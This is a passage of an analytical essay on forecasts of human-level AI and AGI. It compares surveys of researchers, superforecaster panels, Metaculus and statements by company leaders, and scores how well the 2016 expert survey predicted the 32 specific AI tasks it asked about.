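The date given for human-level AI moved later between 2013 and 2016, even though AI progressed rapidly. The most likely reason is the stricter definition, which AI Impacts adopted partly because it worried that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

For the next six years the date hardly moved, and then it came 13 years closer in just over one. The 2022 survey closed in August, and the next one opened in October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers also invited authors from four more publication venues in 2023, but these newcomers held similar opinions to the others. The date for full automation moved differently, 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier. (The 2016 figure of 2136 is the later paper's and differs slightly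 from the original 122 years.)

Nearly all the publicity went to the HLMI date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 answers to the two questions and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the publicized HLMI date. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving a chance below 1% by 2048 and another quarter giving one above 60%. Adamczewski recommended never reducing such results to a single year.

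People still misquote survey dates for human-level AI. A recent forum post, *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, gives 2040 as the median from the survey of 2,778 researchers, but the paper gives 2047.

### The spread in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May. For the panel, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it has.

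The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a 50% chance by 2047 on the same condition. News reports usually leave out the condition. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and their overall chance passes 50% in about 2057.

The most-cited researchers of 2013 also gave 2050, but this doesn't show that expert opinion has stayed the same. The panel's definition requires much more skill, though it leaves out physical work. The dates from the 2023 survey and the panel are also open to doubt, because both were 24 years ahead, and Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever they are made.

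Public forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner. According to the forum post, in February 2026 the community of Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In October 2022, its median date for a strong form of AGI was 2040.

The dates have moved both earlier and later. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked a group of well-known forecasters and found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, including the Metaculus community and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier again.

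The heads of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. The forum post lists Elon Musk of xAI as expecting AGI by the end of 2026, less than four weeks away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as giving it about a 50% chance by 2030. In October the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that Hassabis now expected AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

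The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, changed its dates sharply in November. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7 times. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They wrote the analysis quickly, warned that it might contain modelling errors, and relied largely on one company's data.

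| Forecaster | Forecast | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | By the end of 2026 | AGI |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | AI that can automate all white-collar work |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Within two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Metaculus community, February 2026 | 50% by 2033 | AGI |
| Researchers, 2023 survey | 50% by 2047 | Every task better and more cheaply |
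| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 50% by 2047, if before 2100 | Top professionals' non-physical work |
| Experts, spring 2026 | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 | Top professionals' non-physical work |
| Researchers, 2023 survey | 50% by 2116 | Every job better and more cheaply |

Differences in definition explain only part of this range. Lifland and colleagues and the institute's panel forecast fairly similar events, but their dates are more than 20 years apart.

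Recent short-term forecasts favour the earlier dates. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR measured just over three hours for a new Anthropic model, double the figure when the survey began. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

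Todd suggests that what company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years gives a date between 2028 and 2035. The rule is based on forecasts of a few months and may not hold over several years, but even 2035 is more than a decade earlier than the panel's median.

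## Forecasts for specific AI tasks in the 2016 survey

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach human level and when it would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Most dates for human-level AI still lie ahead, but many dates for the tasks have passed, so the task forecasts can show how well the people building AI understood where it was going.

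### How the researchers answered

Each of the 352 respondents was asked about four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so as few as 24 people judged some tasks. Some respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a task was feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. As AI Impacts worded the question, a task was feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

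The results exist in two forms, which people often mix up. The simpler form is the median answer. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of writing a school history essay good enough for a high grade within seven years, or by 2023. For the published paper, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves of everyone who had judged the task, and took the year in which the average passed 50%. This gave a later date for the essay, 2026, because people who answered with probabilities rather than years were more doubtful, as they were about human-level AI. Their median chance for an essay within ten years was only 25%.

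The published dates put 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. Separate questions covered whole jobs, and the published dates for these were 2027 for truck driving, 2031 for retail sales and 2053 for surgery.

Respondents were somewhat less established than a sample of non-respondents, averaging 8.6 years in the field and 2,741 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,528 citations. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, and found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a person expected human-level AI.

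### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, was the first of two people to grade the 32 task forecasts that year. Nobody can observe feasibility directly, so Levermore counted a task as feasible if an AI system had publicly done it by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. Because building the system could take up to a year, Levermore compared the results with what respondents had expected after 5.5 years.

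The survey gave only three probabilities for each task, so Levermore rounded down to the nearest one. The survey put the chance of AI writing the school essay at 10% after two years, 50% after seven and 90% after fifteen. At 5.5 years, the task had passed its 10% date but not its 50% date, so it counted as a 10% forecast. Levermore ruled that no AI had yet done it, so the forecast scored 0.01. The opposite ruling would have made the score 0.81. Tasks that had not reached their 10% date also counted as 10%.

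| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Scores added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore estimated that, without the rounding, the respondents had expected about nine tasks to be finished by then. Levermore judged that ten had been, but thought the true number could be anywhere from seven to fifteen.

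*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* first gave a score of 0.19, which some readers still quote, but Levermore changed two rulings within days and the final score is 0.21. The whole increase came from the new ruling that AI could explain its moves in games, a task to which the respondents had given a 10% chance. The other change, on whether AI could beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2, did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

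Levermore then asked how the respondents would have scored if all their dates had been later or earlier, or shuffled among the tasks. Some of Levermore's figures for these cases don't follow from the rounding rule in the post, so the last column gives figures recalculated from the published table.

| Dates | Levermore's score | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 | 0.23 |
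| As the respondents gave them | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times closer | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times closer | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.27 on average |

The respondents' own dates still score best, but by a smaller margin. Levermore's 0.31 came from a single random shuffle that happened to score badly.

### The 32 tasks in December 2026

In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded the same tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly* and gave a year for each one that AI had done. The two graders disagreed only on the school essay, which Alexander counted as done in 2023. In the tables below, years up to 2023 are Alexander's. "Unsettled" means that neither grader counted the task as done in 2023 and it is uncertain whether any system has fully met the survey's wording since.

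| Maths, code and reasoning | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Published 50% date | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US university maths contest | 15, 35, 55 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 10, 50, 90 | 2059 | 2026 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 3, 10, 20 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 3, 5, 10 | 2022 | 2022 |
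| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 3, 5, 10 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 5, 10, 15 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 5, 10, 15 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 5, 10, 20 | 2031 | Unsettled |

The respondents' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. By September 2026, according to Todd, models scored 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems with known answers. That month AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Systems that can do this can match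 the best Putnam entrants, about 24 years earlier than the published forecast.

AI completed the theorem task more than 30 years earlier than forecast, though a strict judge could object. The task required AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and people had already posed the open problems that AI solved. Researchers' forecasts were still far off in December 2024. Todd reports a survey from that month in which the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize calibre in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in less than two years.

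The coding verdicts depend on how strictly the phrase "given only" is read. The survey described a system "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, meaning a neural network that would learn the method from them. The language models that write such code were trained on many copies of it. Levermore and Alexander both allowed this, but a strict reading would rule it out.

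| Language, sound and images | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Published 50% date | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2, 7, 15 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 5, 10, 20 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | 2028 | 2021 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | | 2021 |
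| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 3, 7, 15 | 2024 | Unsettled |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 5, 10, 15 | 2025 | Unsettled |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 4.5, 8, 20 | 2025 | Unsettled |
| Do telephone banking as well as staff | 3, 6, 10 | 2024 | Unsettled |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 5, 10, 15 | 2026 | Unsettled |
| Translate a new language from one bilingual text | 10, 20, 50 | 2033 | Unsettled |
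| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 5, 10, 20 | 2027 | Unsettled |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 5, 10, 20 | 2027 | Unsettled |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 10, 30, 50 | 2049 | Unsettled |

The essay forecast impressed Alexander most, because the median answer in 2016 was exactly right. The ruling on whether AI has done this task also affects Levermore's score for the respondents most directly. Counting the essay as done in February 2023 would raise that score from 0.21 to 0.24.

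AI was close to translating and reading aloud well enough in 2023, and models have improved a lot since, so it has probably done both. The songs and the bestseller are harder to judge, because whether one is "good enough" to make the charts is a matter of opinion until it does. In late 2023, researchers in the larger survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI at least an even chance of imitating a popular musician's new song by 2028. They gave the same odds to AI building a payment website from scratch and to AI downloading and fine-tuning a language model by itself. Coding agents can probably do both of these software tasks already.

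| Games, robots and jobs | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Published 50% date | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 1, 3, 5.5 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 2019 | Unsettled |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft 2 | 2, 5, 10 | 2022 | Unsettled |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2, 5, 10 | 2023 | Unsettled |
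| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | 2025 | Unsettled |
| Play a random game like a novice after ten minutes | 5, 10, 15 | 2028 | Unsettled |
| Beat the best Go players after as few games as they have played | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 2034 | Unsettled |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2, 5.5, 10 | 2022 | Unsettled |
| Assemble any Lego set | 5, 10, 15 | 2024 | Unsettled |
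| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km in a city | 5, 10, 20 | 2028 | Unsettled |
| Drive trucks for a living | 5, 10, 20 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Work in retail sales | 5, 13.5, 20 | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Work as a surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 2053 | Not yet due |

The median respondent gave AI an even chance of doing the laundry task by the end of 2021. Both graders found that it still couldn't in 2023, so the forecast was too early even if robots can do the task now. AI had also missed the median dates for telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari test by then. Angry Birds was the worst miss, because the median respondent was 90% sure that AI would beat the best players by mid-2022.

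These misses may reflect laboratories' priorities more than the limits of AI. The survey asked what a top laboratory could do within a year if it tried, and few laboratories have any reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. Levermore acknowledged that counting only public successes understates what was feasible. StarCraft is harder to judge. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of ranked human players, but DeepMind did not show that it could beat the very best of them half the time. A year later DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games that researchers commonly use, yet neither grader accepted the Atari task as done.

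General models have also become much better at games. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, perhaps close to the time a ten-year-old would need. That doesn't show that a model can learn any game in ten minutes.

The median forecast for truck driving was ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026, although the published date is 2027. The American company Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025. The survey question was about machines doing the whole job at lower cost than people, and driving selected highways is only part of that job.

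### Scoring the ten-year forecasts

Some respondents gave the probability that each task would be achieved within ten years. Levermore could not score these forecasts because the deadline was still three years away. It passed in mid-2026, so they can now be scored, and without rounding.

The median probabilities for all 32 tasks add up to 12.9, so the respondents expected about 13 tasks to be feasible by now. The tables above show 13 that AI has clearly done. The theorem task counts even though AI solved the most impressive open problems a few months after the deadline, because the survey defined a task as feasible if it could be done with a year's work or less.

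The forecast total was almost exactly right, but the respondents were poor at predicting which tasks would be finished. They gave the 13 finished tasks an average chance of 42%, and the 19 unsettled ones 40%. If none of the unsettled tasks counts as feasible, the Brier score is 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three tasks account for 30% of that score. The median respondent gave the Putnam contest and the theorems 5% each, and Angry Birds 90%. Even if a judge settled every doubtful task in the respondents' favour, the score would be 0.22.

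The people who gave dates instead of probabilities were more optimistic. Interpolating between their three points suggests they expected AI to do about 19 of the 32 tasks by December 2026. If AI has done only 13, they overestimated the number by about half, but if it has also done most of the unsettled ones, they underestimated it. The published dates average both groups' answers, so part of their apparent accuracy comes from combining cautious forecasts with bolder ones.

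### How other forecasters did

The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, asked narrower questions, many with numerical answers, which left much less room for dispute about the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome for four of the AI questions.

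| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four. The outcomes all reflect the same surge in language models, so the errors are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

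The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which such formulas predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

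Todd's review of October 2026 shows that forecasters continued to underestimate AI. In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

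Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed it might fall back to its earlier pace. Todd also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points, when going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on employment or economic output by now.

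Some later forecasts of AI progress were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts for the end of 2025, made only about a year ahead, and found the median close on most benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and models scored 82%.

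The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, erred in the other direction by predicting progress that was too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75%. That error is small compared with the 28 years by which the researchers of December 2024 seem to have misjudged unsolved mathematics.

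### Skill or luck

Alexander counted six tasks that AI did earlier than the 2016 median answer and six that came later, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". The strongest reason to doubt that accuracy is the survey's repeat in summer 2022, when AI Impacts put the same questions to almost entirely new respondents. Nine tasks came earlier than that group expected and none came later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

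| Task | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2022 | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explaining game moves | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| School essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2026 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

In 2022 the median respondent thought AI was five years away from winning at poker, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals three years earlier. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it had done five more of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

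Alexander suspects that many people answer such questions with whatever number of years sounds reasonable, so a task that seems hard but possible is "about ten years off" whether the year is 2016 or 2022. The median date moved by three years between the two surveys, halfway between the six years expected if people did only this and the zero expected if they had a firm view of each task.

The 2016 answers show some sign of the same habit. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median forecast put a 50% chance of success at exactly ten years. AI did six of those tasks within about six years, while the other nine are still unsettled after more than ten. A ten-year forecast can be right on average even if it fits both groups equally badly.

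Levermore's score of 0.21 for the survey is also less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. AI had done ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, or 31%. Someone who knew only that total could have given every task a 31% chance and scored the same. Nobody knew the total in 2016, though, and the respondents deserve some credit for coming so close to it. They also had some sense of which tasks would come first, since by February 2023 AI had done four of the eight tasks they rated most likely and only six of the other 24. By 2026, the maths results had eliminated that advantage.

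The 2022 respondents did worse in some respects but much better on two mathematical tasks, bringing the Putnam date forward by 24 years and the theorem date by 29. Language models had begun to solve maths problems by then, so researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for the tasks where the evidence had changed most and kept giving stock answers for the rest.

The 2016 group therefore judged the overall pace of progress well for several years, partly because its errors cancelled out. That kind of accuracy is of little use for the group's best-known forecast, its 2061 date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date depends on the slowest task, so AI proving theorems earlier than forecast doesn't make up for it folding shirts later than forecast.
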